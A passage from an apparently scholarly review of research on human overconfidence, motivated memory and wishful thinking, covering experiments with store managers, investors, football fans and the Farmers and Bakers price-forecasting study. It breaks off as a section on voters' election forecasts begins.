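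Drobner and Goerg's result also seems to conflict with that of Benoît and colleagues, who told half their participants that a quiz measured intelligence and found that this did not make them bet on themselves more often. But the experiments tested different things. Benoît and colleagues gave their message before the quiz and measured confidence without feedback, while Drobner and Goerg gave theirs afterwards and measured how people responded to news. Caring about a result may have little effect on people's first guess but more on how they respond to later evidence.

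Some participants also protected themselves by playing down the test or their effort. The more bad signals people received, the less important they said the test was for success in study and work, and the less effort they said they had put into it. People with the same score received different numbers of bad signals by chance, so the bad news must have caused these answers. This is self-serving bias in its older sense. It was strongest among people who ended up less confident than Bayes' rule implied. They may have accepted the bad news about their rank and decided that the rank mattered less. Nobody paid participants for these answers, so some may have been making excuses they did not believe.

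## Memory, workplace records and the social use of overconfidence

Students in Mobius and colleagues' study moved their beliefs only about a third as far as Bayes' rule requires, but even people who learn that slowly should see themselves fairly accurately after enough feedback. Employees and students get feedback for years, and many still overrate themselves. One possible reason is that they forget some of it. A student who accepts a bad mark in May but has forgotten it by September starts the new year as confident as before.

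### Bad news that wears off

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave participants an IQ-type test and asked how well they thought they had done compared with others. They then received partly random feedback, so people with the same score could get good or bad news. One group stated their beliefs again straight away, and another did so a month later without advance warning. Zimmermann asked a third group, also after a month, to recall the feedback itself.

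Right after the feedback, both good and bad news changed people's beliefs. A month later, the good news still had its effect, but people who had received bad news had returned to their original beliefs. People also recalled good feedback more accurately than bad. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain these differences, because it would weaken the effect of both kinds of news. Nor do worse memories among the people who got bad news, because the feedback was partly random.

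The difference shrank a lot when Zimmermann told participants in advance that they would have to state their beliefs again, and also when he paid much more for accurate recall. The second result suggests that some participants could still remember the bad news when they were paid enough. Part of what looks like forgetting may be a reluctance to search for an unpleasant memory.

Someone who knows that she forgets criticism should be suspicious when she remembers none, so it may seem odd that people can fool themselves in this way. Amelio and Zimmermann (2023), in *Motivated Memory in Economics*, explain how a 2002 model by Bénabou and Tirole deals with this. The person in the model procrastinates: she wants to work hard tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes she will want to do less. She gains from forgetting a discouraging result because she will then be more confident tomorrow and work harder.

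Suppose that 50 of 100 students get a critical comment on an essay and the other 50 get no comment. Half of the criticised students forget the comment, which leaves 75 students who remember nothing, 25 of whom were criticised. A student who remembers no comment but understands how her memory works should therefore think there is a one-in-three chance that she was criticised. The 25 who forgot are then too confident and the 50 who were never criticised are not confident enough, but the average belief in the class is correct. Forgetting makes people overconfident on average only if some of them don't realise how selectively they forget. Zimmermann's participants behaved as though they didn't realise this, since their beliefs returned to their old level after bad news.

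### Managers who learn their rank every quarter

A month is short compared with a career, and participants may not care much about a laboratory test. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) examines store managers at a food and beverage chain. Every quarter the company ranked all the managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review. The rank determined their bonus, typically about 36% of base salary in the best fifth and 13% in the worst. Each manager received a table with the complete ranking and discussed it with a superior.

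In late 2015, 239 managers took part in a study during their regular meetings. They predicted which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and could earn about $22 if they were right. They also had to recall their second-quarter rank, which they had learned roughly two months earlier, and could earn $1.50 if they came within ten places. The researchers paid out only one of the study's ten parts, chosen at random, and promised not to show anyone's answers to the company.

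A third of the managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth, and only about 10% predicted the bottom fifth. In the end, 47% had predicted too high and 17% too low. Huffman and colleagues applied the test that Burks and colleagues had used on truck drivers, and could not reject the possibility that the managers were unbiased and had private information, even though their predictions looked overconfident.

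The company's records allow a stricter test. Benoît and Dubra objected to the driving surveys because researchers don't know what evidence drivers have about their own skill. Here the most important evidence was the past rankings, which the researchers had back to 2008. Of the managers who finished in the bottom fifth one quarter, 43% were there again the next quarter and only 5% reached the top fifth. Some of them may have had private reasons for optimism, such as a promising new employee. But a manager who thinks the top fifth is her most likely result must give it more than a 20% chance. Under the limit *x* · *q* ≤ *y*, with *y* at 5%, fewer than a quarter of these managers could reasonably predict the top fifth. If nobody had past results to go on, *y* would be 20% and almost everyone could reasonably predict it.

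Huffman and colleagues compared the managers' predictions with several benchmarks. One was a regression based on the last eight quarters, which covered only the 77 managers with long enough records. Another was the manager's own most frequent past result. A third was the result a Bayesian learner would consider most likely if she began with equal odds of being each of five types of manager and updated those odds after every ranking.

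| Benchmark | Managers who predicted higher | Managers who predicted lower | Average gap, in fifths of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result in the next ranking | 47% | 17% | 0.60 |
| Regression on past rankings | 48% | 21% | 0.47 |
| Own most frequent past result | 43% | 25% | 0.41 |
| Bayesian learner | 45% | 26% | about 0.4 |
| Bayesian learner with private information | 43% | 25% | not given |

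For the last row, the researchers let each manager receive an extra private signal and chose the kind of signal that brought the model closest to the managers' actual predictions. This hardly improved the fit, because the managers already had strong evidence from the rankings, and a private signal strong enough to outweigh that evidence can be favourable for only a few people.

According to the Bayesian model, two years in the job is long enough to correct even quite extreme initial overconfidence, yet managers with more than two years' experience were as overconfident as newer ones. About 35% of them predicted the right fifth, compared with 36% of newer managers. This is stronger evidence of bias than any survey of drivers provides. Feedback may still help, though. Of the managers who ended up in the bottom fifth, 51% had predicted the middle fifth or better, compared with 95% of the lowest-scoring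 truck drivers on a numeracy test for which they had no past results. The jobs and tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the managers' errors were clearly smaller.

### What the managers remembered

The best-ranked managers recalled their second-quarter rank quite accurately. Errors were common among lower-ranked managers, and most were flattering. Overall, 56% of managers recalled a rank more than ten places better than the true one, 24% recalled one more than ten places worse, and the average error was over 30 places in their own favour. Managers at the bottom can only err upwards, but the result was similar without the lowest fifth. Recalled and actual rank were still strongly correlated, at 0.71.

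Managers were also more accurate, and leaned less toward flattering answers, when they recalled a bonus score that depended mainly on other stores in their area. This difference suggests that people protect their memories of their own performance in particular, since general optimism about the past would not produce it.

The managers with flattering memories were the most likely to make overconfident predictions. With the regression benchmark, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With the most frequent past result as the benchmark, which covers more managers, the difference was 15 to 18 points, with a margin of about 16. These estimates are imprecise, but the link had the expected direction in 41 of the 42 versions of the analysis that Huffman and colleagues ran with a full set of control variables, and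 it was statistically significant in 30. Once they accounted for what managers remembered, the actual second-quarter result was not significantly related to the predictions.

The researchers then added faulty memory to the Bayesian model. They used managers' actual memory errors to estimate how often someone in the fourth quintile, for example, remembers being in the second. Some simulated managers remembered accurately, some misremembered without knowing it, and some misremembered but allowed for that possibility. This model came much closer to the managers' real predictions. Only 24% of managers were more confident than it implied and 23% were less, so the overconfidence had almost disappeared, and the researchers could not reject the model statistically. Part of the good fit comes from assigning each manager to whichever of the three types best matched that manager's own prediction, but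 even the worst-fitting single type came closer than the models without faulty memory.

None of this shows that the false memories caused the overconfidence. A manager may forget her rank and guess a good one because she is already sure she is good at her job. The wish to be a good manager could also produce both errors separately.

### How solid the evidence on memory is

Amelio and Zimmermann reviewed eleven economics studies of motivated memory. Zimmermann was partly judging his own work, but the two are open about the gaps in the evidence. Only two of the eleven studies randomly varied something that could give people a motive to misremember. One is Zimmermann's, and the other, by Gödker and colleagues, concerns investing. Participants in the investing study chose between a stock and a safe bond and then watched a series of returns. Those who had chosen the stock later recalled too many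 of its good returns and were too optimistic about it.

Several other studies found the same pattern outside the laboratory:

- **Investors.** Fernbach and Walters (2021) recruited about 900 investors, mostly men, for three studies. Investors recalled the returns on their most important recent trades and then looked up the real figures, which were lower. The journal version, *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, reports that investors both distorted returns and forgot some trades selectively. Those with larger errors were more overconfident and traded more often.
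- **School students.** Roy-Chowdhury followed teenagers who reported their mathematics grades twice a year. They tended to remember better grades than they had received, and their later self-confidence depended on the grades they remembered, not on the real ones.
- **Gym members.** Sial and colleagues compared the recollections of 1,292 members with attendance records. People overestimated how often they had gone, and those who did so also tended to overestimate how often they would go in future.

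Conlon also observes that people with biased expectations about the future often have matching biases about the past. But these field studies have the same weakness as the managers study, because nobody assigned the investors or students their results at random.

Other findings limit the claim or count against it. When Gödker and colleagues paid much more for accurate recall, the memory bias disappeared on average, and the bias Zimmermann found also shrank with higher payments. Announcing the memory test beforehand has a similar effect. In most of the studies, the test came as a surprise and the payments were modest. The same concern applies to the managers, since $1.50 gave them little reason to search their memories. However, the rankings decided a good part of their pay, so they already had a reason to remember them.

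An experiment by Galeotti and colleagues also casts doubt on self-image as the motive. Participants could cheat for money in a game and were asked to recall their reports three weeks later. When they were about to decide whether to give some of the money back, those who had cheated misremembered significantly more than people who had no chance to cheat. When only their self-image was at stake, the difference was not significant. Perhaps people distort their memories mainly when doing so is useful to them.

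### Confidence as a way to persuade others

One social use of overconfidence is convincing other people. Trivers and von Hippel trace self-deception to this use, pointing out that a liar has to keep track of two versions of events and may give himself away. If they are right, people should become more confident when they expect to have to impress someone.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). In their main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test. The researchers then told a random half that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", played by other participants, that they had done well. Next, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four and was paid for accuracy. An unbiased group would average 50%.

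| | Told they would have to persuade | Not told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (288 people) | 62.0% | 57.8% | 4.2 points |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 60.8% | 54.4% | 6.4 points |

The first difference is barely significant, and it loses significance if one very pessimistic person in the second group is excluded. The follow-up is therefore important, and with both samples combined the effect is about six points, with a margin of error of three. The payment method may have inflated both groups' averages, as in other bets on oneself, but it can't explain much of the difference between the groups. Everyone had finished the test before hearing about the employers, so the prospect of persuading the employers could not have improved anyone's score.

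In the second part, the researchers tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Each person who had to persuade others got a hint about their result that was right three times in four, so luck made some people more confident than others with equally good results. The persuaders then met four employers face to face and said only how likely they thought it was that they were in the top two. Employers earned money for judging them accurately. A ten-point rise in private confidence raised the employers' estimates by 3.2 points, and still by 2.9 points after the researchers accounted for the number people stated, so manner seems to have mattered as well as words.

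The results supported the theory less well in a version of the experiment where employers first had a short lesson in spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected real confidence to be more useful against alert listeners, since self-deception is supposed to hide the signs of lying, but the estimated effect was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, gave participants a 30-question general-knowledge test and then two paid tasks in random order. In one, they estimated their score and rank, with prizes for the most accurate. In the other, they wrote a short essay to convince five reviewers that they had done well. Participants didn't know about the second task until they had finished the first. Those who wrote the essay first were more confident in their later estimates, even though the two groups had performed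 about equally well and the prizes rewarded accuracy. The researchers ran the study online and repeated part of it in a laboratory, with similar results.

They also varied what participants could learn about their answers. Some learned nothing, some saw which of their answers to ten representative questions were right, and some chose ten questions to check. According to Solda, those who had to persuade others chose more of the easier questions, so their feedback was better than their performance warranted. More confident participants also convinced the reviewers more often.

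The essay group may instead have convinced themselves by writing, because they estimated their scores after arguing in writing for their own success. The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argue that people reason largely to persuade, and Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes self-persuasion as a by-product of such reasoning. Schwardmann and van der Weele's result is harder to explain that way, because their participants stated their beliefs before trying to persuade anyone.

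Contrary to the earlier findings, Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, report no motivated beliefs in strategic interactions. The benefit of confidence may depend on the audience, as the lesson in spotting lies suggests. Soldà and colleagues cite a study outside the laboratory of 894 high school boys, in which those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular over two school years, though other traits of confident boys could explain their rise in popularity.

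### When confidence lowers effort

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people have a reason to be overconfident because confidence makes them work harder. In Drobner's simulated labour market, where people had to judge from their earnings whether effort paid off, overconfidence made them work less. *Misguided Effort*, a summary of the experiment from the Swiss distance-learning university FernUni Schweiz, explains how they went wrong.

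Suppose a woman believes she is in the top half of workers when she is in the bottom half. Her first earnings are disappointing. Because she has ruled out low ability as the reason, she concludes that effort brings little reward and stops trying. Overconfident participants made this mistake and cut their effort. Underconfident participants made the reverse mistake, crediting effort with results that their ability had produced.

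Drobner's participants earned less than they could have only because they were unsure what effort was worth. The store managers received a detailed table every quarter, and their company kept telling them that their work affected their bonus. This may be why the overconfident managers performed no worse than the others. However, they tended to hire fewer assistant managers, and in an experiment on delegation they gave their employees less discretion.

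## Wishful thinking about events outside one's control

A store manager who predicts that she will finish in the top fifth can work harder to get there, and she may make the prediction partly to motivate herself. Her forecast is therefore weak evidence of how wishing alone affects belief. To isolate this effect, researchers ask about events people cannot influence, such as the next card in a deck, a future price or a professional football game.

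### Guessing the next card

In the oldest of these experiments, the researcher tells participants how many cards in a deck are marked and makes drawing one either good or bad for them. Participants then predict whether the next card will be marked. Marks introduced the method in 1951, and Irwin used it in a well-known study in 1953. Participants reliably predict a marked card more often when it would win them money.

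Guessing that a drawn card will be the desirable, marked kind is weak evidence about belief, because participants know the odds. If five cards in ten are marked, both guesses are equally likely to be right, so the pleasant guess is not a mistake. If only three are marked, guessing "marked" is a mistake, but the person may still know that the chance is 30%.

Researchers who asked people for probabilities often found no wishful thinking. Bar-Hillel and Budescu failed to find a reliable effect in 1995 and have called the bias "elusive". *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experiments that had varied what people wanted. Wishes clearly affected yes-or-no predictions but did not clearly affect ratings of probability or confidence. Krizan and Windschitl called the evidence for the bias "surprisingly thin" and noted that a wish might even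 make people less optimistic.

Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments created a wish by offering a small prize, such as $5, but people may care far more about their team winning or an illness passing. Strong wishes could distort beliefs even if weak ones do not. But researchers cannot easily assign strong wishes at random, so a study of football fans has to deal with the possibility that fans know different things from other people.

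### Plaintiffs, gamblers and selective reading

Randomly assigning people an interest in an outcome does not show that wishes bias their beliefs if the interest also changes what they pay attention to. In the lawsuit experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, participants who represented the plaintiff predicted higher awards from the judge than those who represented the defendant. Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, points out that participants also had to negotiate with the other side. Someone preparing to argue for the plaintiff has good reason to study the plaintiff's best points. If she then forgets that she read the file selectively, she will predict a high award even if her wishes have not affected her judgment. Selective reading would also explain why the gap between the two sides' predictions shrank when participants learned their roles only after reading the file.

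In a 1968 study of horse racing by Knox and Inkster, gamblers were more confident in a horse after betting on it. The bet gave them a reason to want the horse to win, but it also tested their judgment, so they may have been protecting their opinion of themselves. A cleaner test would give people a stake in an outcome that doesn't reflect on them, and give both sides the same evidence.

### Farmers and Bakers

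Mayraz ran such a test with 145 Oxford students, none of them studying economics, finance or business. The students looked at twelve charts of wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and forecast each price on day 100. The prices were all between £4,000 and £16,000.

In half the sessions, students were "Farmers", who had spent £4,000 growing wheat and would sell it at the day-100 price. In the other half, they were "Bakers", who would buy wheat at that price to make bread worth £16,000. Every £1,000 of imaginary profit earned a student £1 in real money, so a Farmer wanted a high price and a Baker wanted a low one. Both also earned a bonus for accuracy, under a proper scoring rule. One chart, drawn at random, determined each student's pay.

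The Farmers' average forecast was £10,118 and the Bakers' was £9,728, a gap of £390 with a standard error of £130. The gap is only about 3% of the possible range of prices, but three times its standard error. Excluding four students whose forecasts were far from everyone else's raises the gap to £430.

Students who disliked risk had a reason to forecast the opposite of what they wanted. A Farmer loses money when the price is low, so she could insure herself by forecasting a low price and collecting the accuracy bonus if it came true. When an earlier version of the paper, Mayraz (2011), leaves out 13 students who admitted shading their forecasts, the gap grows to £452. The true effect of the wish may therefore be somewhat larger than £390.

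With the four outliers excluded, the gap was £589 among students who were more confident in their forecasts and £264 among the rest. It was also larger among students who thought that market prices are predictable. Both differences are on the edge of statistical significance, but they are some evidence against the explanation that students thought forecasting prices was hopeless and picked a number they liked. If that were the reason, the least confident students should have shown the largest bias.

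One weakness is that Mayraz assigned roles to twelve sessions, not to individual students, but the standard error treats students as independent. But students made their forecasts individually on computers, so there was little reason for errors to be correlated within a session.

### Two models of how a wish changes a forecast

Mayraz's experiment also compares two explanations of the bias. In his own model, *Priors and Desires*, a wish works like a piece of evidence. A person multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by a factor that grows with what she would gain from it, and then scales the results so that they add up to one:

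belief with a stake ∝ belief without a stake × e^(ψ × payoff)

The number ψ measures how optimistic a person is. It is zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist. For example, a Farmer would earn £5 more from a high price than from a low one, and without bias she would think the two equally likely. If her ψ is 0.1 per pound, she multiplies the odds of the high price by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and believes it has a 62% chance. She does not notice this distortion, and she makes the best decisions she can given her distorted belief.

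Price forecasts have many possible outcomes. Suppose that without a stake, a student's beliefs would follow a bell curve with variance σ², and that her pay changes by κ pounds for every pound on the price. Multiplying the bell curve by the wish factor produces another bell curve of the same width, whose centre has moved by

shift = ψκσ²

Farmers' forecasts rise and Bakers' fall by this amount. The shift grows with the stake, and it grows with uncertainty because vague evidence leaves more room for wishful thinking. The accuracy bonus is not in the formula because the distortion happens before the person considers what an error would cost.

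In the second model, *optimal expectations*, published by Brunnermeier and Parker in 2005, people in effect choose their beliefs. A Farmer enjoys looking forward to a high price, but a forecast that is too high will lower her accuracy bonus. She puts a weight of η on the pleasure of anticipation and 1 − η on the money she will actually receive. Raising her expected price by one pound adds ηκ to her pleasure. Its cost is (1 − η) × α × shift/σ², where α is the size of the bonus, so each further step away from the honest forecast costs more than the last. The best belief is the one at which the gain and the cost are equal:

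shift = (η/(1 − η)) × κσ²/α

The two formulas differ mainly in α. If people choose their beliefs, a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth, but if their wishes affect their judgment involuntarily, the larger bonus should not change the bias.

Mayraz offered a maximum bonus of £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session. The table leaves out the four outliers, and the last column shows what the theory of optimal expectations predicts if the gap at £1 is correct.

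| Maximum bonus | Students | Gap between Farmers and Bakers | Standard error | Gap predicted by optimal expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 73 | £382 | £153 | £382 |
| £2 | 25 | £320 | £262 | £191 |
| £5 | 43 | £575 | £200 | £76 |

The gap did not shrink as the bonus grew. With the outliers included, it rose from £206 to £461 and then £662. Mayraz tested both predictions and could reject the one from optimal expectations (p = 0.014) but not the one from his own model (p = 0.44).

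These groups are small, and the standard errors are so large that the gap could have fallen by a third, or doubled, without showing up clearly in the results. The £1 sessions also include 26 students who had only half the usual stake in the price, which both models predict should reduce the bias. Without them, the gap at £1 would have been about £450, closer to the £575 at the top. The data are therefore evidence against a fall to one-fifth, but not against a modest fall.

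Both models pass the other tests about equally well. The gap was £578 on the charts students felt least certain about and £282 on the others. It was £469 at the full stake and £257 at half the stake, as both models imply, though the difference between stakes could easily be due to chance.

Taken literally, Mayraz's formula gives implausible answers for larger stakes. Suppose the students' uncertainty had a standard deviation of £1,500, an invented but reasonable figure. A gap of £430 then implies a ψ of about 0.1 per pound. Someone with £100 at stake on an even chance would multiply the odds of winning by e^10, or about 22,000, and be practically certain of winning. Even optimistic gamblers are not that confident, so the effect of a stake must level off at some point.

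### A replication that found the opposite

A modified version of the Farmers and Bakers experiment found the reverse of the original result. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran it online with 181 people and added a neutral group with no role. Participants saw a year of prices and forecast the price ten days later. On average, Bakers forecast prices $427 higher than Farmers did. Farmers' forecasts were $238 below the neutral group's and Bakers' were $189 above, so both groups leaned toward the outcome that was worse for them.

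The difference in payment may matter. Huseynov and colleagues paid $10 for a forecast within $50 of the true price. If participants were also paid real money for their imaginary wheat, those who disliked risk had the same reason as Mayraz's students to insure themselves through their forecasts. That would fit the finding that only Farmers who were relatively willing to take risks forecast high prices. If participants were not paid the wheat profit, they had little reason to wish for a particular price, and the reversal is harder to explain.

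In a second experiment, Huseynov and colleagues asked cattle producers to act as buyers or sellers and predict the market price of bulls they saw on video. The producers tended to be optimistic, but this bias disappeared when they also received standard measures of each bull's breeding value. This agrees with Mayraz's finding that wishes matter less when the evidence is clearer.

Other experiments with money prizes have had mixed results. In Barron's experiment with coloured balls, participants showed no bias toward the profitable urn. A separate 2019 study by Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. Any general bias toward whatever pays a few pounds more is small or depends on task details that nobody has identified.

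### Football fans with $50 at stake

Sport allows researchers to study much stronger wishes. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 fans of American professional football to predict the winner of one game in the second week of the 2010 season. Their favourite team was playing in the game for 407 fans, while the other 363 predicted a game between two teams that were neither their favourite nor their least favourite. Fans were randomly assigned to earn either $5 or $50 in gift certificates for a correct prediction.

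Among fans predicting their own team's game, 81.0% picked their team when the prize was $5 and 75.7% when it was $50. This drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). For 54.5% of these fans, their own team was the right pick, because it was favored by the point spread, the margin by which bookmakers expect one team to beat the other.

Fans of the weaker teams provide the clearest test of wishful thinking, because a well-informed person with no preference would pick the other team. These fans' odds of picking the stronger team were about one-fifth those of neutral fans. Together with the other results, this implies that roughly 60% of them picked their own team, while about a quarter of neutral fans picked the weaker team.

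Even $50 might not be enough to stop a loyal fan from cheering. A fan who privately gives his team a 45% chance gives up only $5 on average by picking it, because the other team would win him the $50 just 10 percentage points more often. Simmons and Massey therefore also looked for "true believers". To count as one, a fan had to:

- give the predicted winner more than a 50% chance
- expect to be more surprised if that team lost than if it won
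- report the highest possible motivation to be accurate
- say that he or she genuinely believed the prediction

The 313 fans who met all four conditions were still biased. Among them, fans of weaker teams had about a quarter of neutral fans' odds of picking the stronger team. The follow-up questions were unpaid, so a fan who had picked his team only to show support could have answered them the same way. But he would have had to do so four times in a row, for no reward, after passing up a better chance of winning $50. According to *Not by desire alone*, a later paper on the bias, studies with rewards this large and studies that randomly assigned which outcome people wanted eased earlier doubts about whether the bias exists.

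### A season of feedback

To test whether fans learn, which a single game cannot show, Massey and colleagues asked fans to predict every game each week for 17 weeks of the 2008 season. Their main analysis covers the 386 fans who answered in at least 14 weeks. Fans earned about $10 on average over the season for accuracy and could see their earnings on a website. The best forecaster each week won a $50 gift card.

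Fans predicted that their favourite team would win 69% of the time, but those teams won only half their games. The bias fell a little in the early weeks and then rose again, and it was as strong after four months as after four weeks. Fans' predictions about their own team did follow the results more closely as the season went on, so they got better at telling the easy games from the hard ones, but they were still too hopeful about both. The store managers also remained overconfident despite regular feedback.

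Fans may pick their favourite team more often because they know more about it or prefer good teams. Massey and colleagues controlled for the point spread, the team's record, its chance of reaching the championship game, how much the fan knew about it and how much of its games the fan had watched. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite before these adjustments, and 16 points more likely after them.

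The study also compared stronger and weaker wishes by asking half the fans each week how badly they wanted their team to win the next game. When this rating was one standard deviation higher, fans were about five percentage points more likely to predict a win. This test comes closest to isolating the effect of the wish, because it accounts for differences in how much fans want to win particular games. But fans gave the rating after making their prediction, and predicting a win may have made them more eager for it. The study also did not assign fans to teams, and controls can't capture everything a loyal fan reads and hears.

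### Electric shocks and lost money

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) again assigned stakes at random, but used a bad outcome that people would dread. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They were told beforehand which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock, so their best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

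The dangerous direction changed between rounds, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the results. The researchers measured wishful thinking as the difference between people's accuracy on safe patterns and on dangerous ones. Someone who sees what she hopes to see will recognise safe patterns easily and miss some dangerous ones. In three later online experiments, the threat was losing money from a sum participants had received at the start.

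| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Bonus for accuracy | Lead in accuracy on safe patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | Whether red or blue dots are more numerous | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points |

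On average, people classified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones correctly. If half the patterns were of each kind, they gave the comforting answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for unbiased people.

Caution about money would have pushed participants the other way, toward reporting the dangerous pattern, so that the bonus would arrive with any loss. Engelmann and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations: that participants thought their answer could prevent the shock, and that fear made them answer at random. In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty, and these ratings showed a similar bias.

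The bias was stronger when the pictures were harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 2 points for the clearest patches and 8 points for the hardest. Mayraz's students and the cattle producers were also more biased when they were more uncertain, and this is the most consistent finding about wishful thinking in these studies.

### When paying for accuracy helps

Engelmann and colleagues expected a larger bonus to reduce the bias, for much the same reason as Brunnermeier and Parker. In their model, a person balances her anxiety against the money she may lose and the mental effort of fooling herself:

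wishful thinking = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how strongly she feels anxiety, q is the chance of the bad outcome if she saw the dangerous pattern, and Z is how bad that outcome would be. M is the accuracy bonus, and λ is the mental strain of self-deception, which is greater when the picture is clear.

The results support the part about clear pictures but not the parts about money. In the first three experiments, raising the bonus 20- to 200-fold did not significantly reduce the bias. In the second, the bias was 16.6 points at the low bonus and 17.0 at the high one. Participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated more, but were no more accurate.

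A larger loss did not increase the bias much either. Raising it from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but added only 2.7 points to the bias, which was not statistically significant. Mayraz's model also fails to explain this result, since it predicts that a loss 50 times as large should move a person's log-odds 50 times as far. People seem to respond to the presence of a threat without calculating how much they would gain from the comforting belief.

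In the fourth experiment, unlike the others, participants could get better evidence through effort. They had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots and could count them. A higher bonus raised accuracy by about 1.6 points overall and hardly changed the average bias. But an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022), reports that about 40% of participants counted more often when the bonus was high. These participants became more accurate and less biased, while the others did not. Those who chose to count may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main results. Still, it suggests that money reduces wishful thinking mainly by making people examine the evidence more carefully. That would explain why a fan with $50 at stake, who can't get better evidence through effort, stays hopeful.

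### Whether fear matters more than hope

In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of monetary outcome as either a loss or a gain. They found wishful thinking again when it was described as a loss, but people leaned toward pessimism when it was described as a gain, as in the study by Huseynov and colleagues. Most earlier laboratory experiments had offered gains, which could explain why many of them found little wishful thinking.

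The prospect of a loss cannot explain every case of wishful thinking. Participants in Mayraz's Farmers and Bakers experiment stood only to gain, and their forecasts still followed their interests. Football fans do not lose money when their team loses, although a defeat may feel much like a loss. The Farmers and Bakers result is now the exception, and a replication with the original payments would help settle whether it is real.

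Participants who showed strong wishful thinking in half of the rounds tended to show it in the other half, with a correlation of about 0.5. Most leaned toward the comforting answer, but some leaned the other way. Those who reported more anxiety were more biased, and in the 2022 version, people who habitually expect the worst to avoid disappointment were less biased. A group with an average bias of a few points can therefore include both strong optimists and people with no bias.

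### Why predictions lean more than probabilities

Many of the clearest results come from questions with only two answers. Krizan and Windschitl found little effect when people rated probabilities instead. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), they also stress the difference between the two kinds of question.

Wishful thinking may look larger in predictions than in probability estimates partly because a prediction forces a choice. Suppose 100 fans' unbiased estimates of their team's chance of winning are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. Half of them should predict a win. If wishful thinking raises every estimate by two percentage points, 60 will predict a win. The share predicting a win rises by ten points because a small change near 50% can reverse a fan's prediction. A researcher could easily miss the two-point shift in a survey of probabilities.

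People may also treat a prediction as a chance to follow a hunch. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues describe an earlier theory that this difference comes from the answer scale. Under that theory, a yes-or-no guess in a card experiment feels arbitrary, so people guess what they hope for, while a scale from 0 to 100% makes them think about the odds. Park and colleagues suspected that the wording of the question mattered too.

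First, 101 people were asked to imagine a colleague asking about a close football game. They thought that asking which team would win invited a hunch more than asking which team was more likely to win, although the two questions should logically have the same answer.

In later experiments, researchers led participants to prefer one contestant, then showed them most of a close basketball game or endurance race. Some participants predicted the winner, and others said who was more likely to win. Both questions offered only two answers, so the answer format could not explain a difference between them. Participants chose their preferred contestant more often when predicting the winner than when judging who was more likely to win. In one of the experiments, this extra bias came from participants whose preferred contestant was the less likely winner. Simmons and Massey's clearest test also relied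 on such participants.

Experts also make wishful predictions, despite having reason to know better. In a 2020 study that Park and colleagues cite, many petroleum specialists predicted that an exploratory well would succeed although they had put its chance of success below 30%. People can therefore predict the outcome they hope for even when they consider it unlikely.

Wishful bets can also distort other people's beliefs. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, defines *wishful betting* as betting more heavily on outcomes one wants, even if one's stated beliefs show little bias. In one of two laboratory markets, traders dealt in shares whose value was the sum of two random numbers, only one of which each trader knew. Either all the traders started with positions that gained from a high value, or all of them started with positions that gained from a low one. Traders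 mistook others' wishful bets for signs of favorable information and adjusted their own beliefs to match. Trading therefore made wishful thinking worse, although one might expect a market to correct it.

A forced prediction thus mixes a person's estimate with a hunch, and the hunch is more biased toward the outcome the person wants. Pre-election surveys may also mix the two, since they often simply ask voters who will win.

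## Surveys of voters' election forecasts

The earliest known measurement of the link between who voters want to win and who they expect to win comes from the 1932 presidential election, in which Franklin Roosevelt beat the sitting president, Herbert Hoover, in a landslide. Hayes (1936), in *The Predictive Ability of Voters*, found that over 90% of Roosevelt's supporters and over 70% of Hoover's had expected their candidate to win. Hayes concluded that voters' expectations are "not merely reasoned judgments based on the best factual data obtainable", and wrote that the cause might be wishful thinking or relying too heavily on the few facts they had. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes.

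### Twelve presidential elections

Since 1952, the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, have asked people before presidential elections whom they will vote for and who they think will win. Granberg and Brent (1983), in *When Prophecy Bends*, compared the two answers for every election up to 1980. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999), in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, reprint the results and extend them to 1996:

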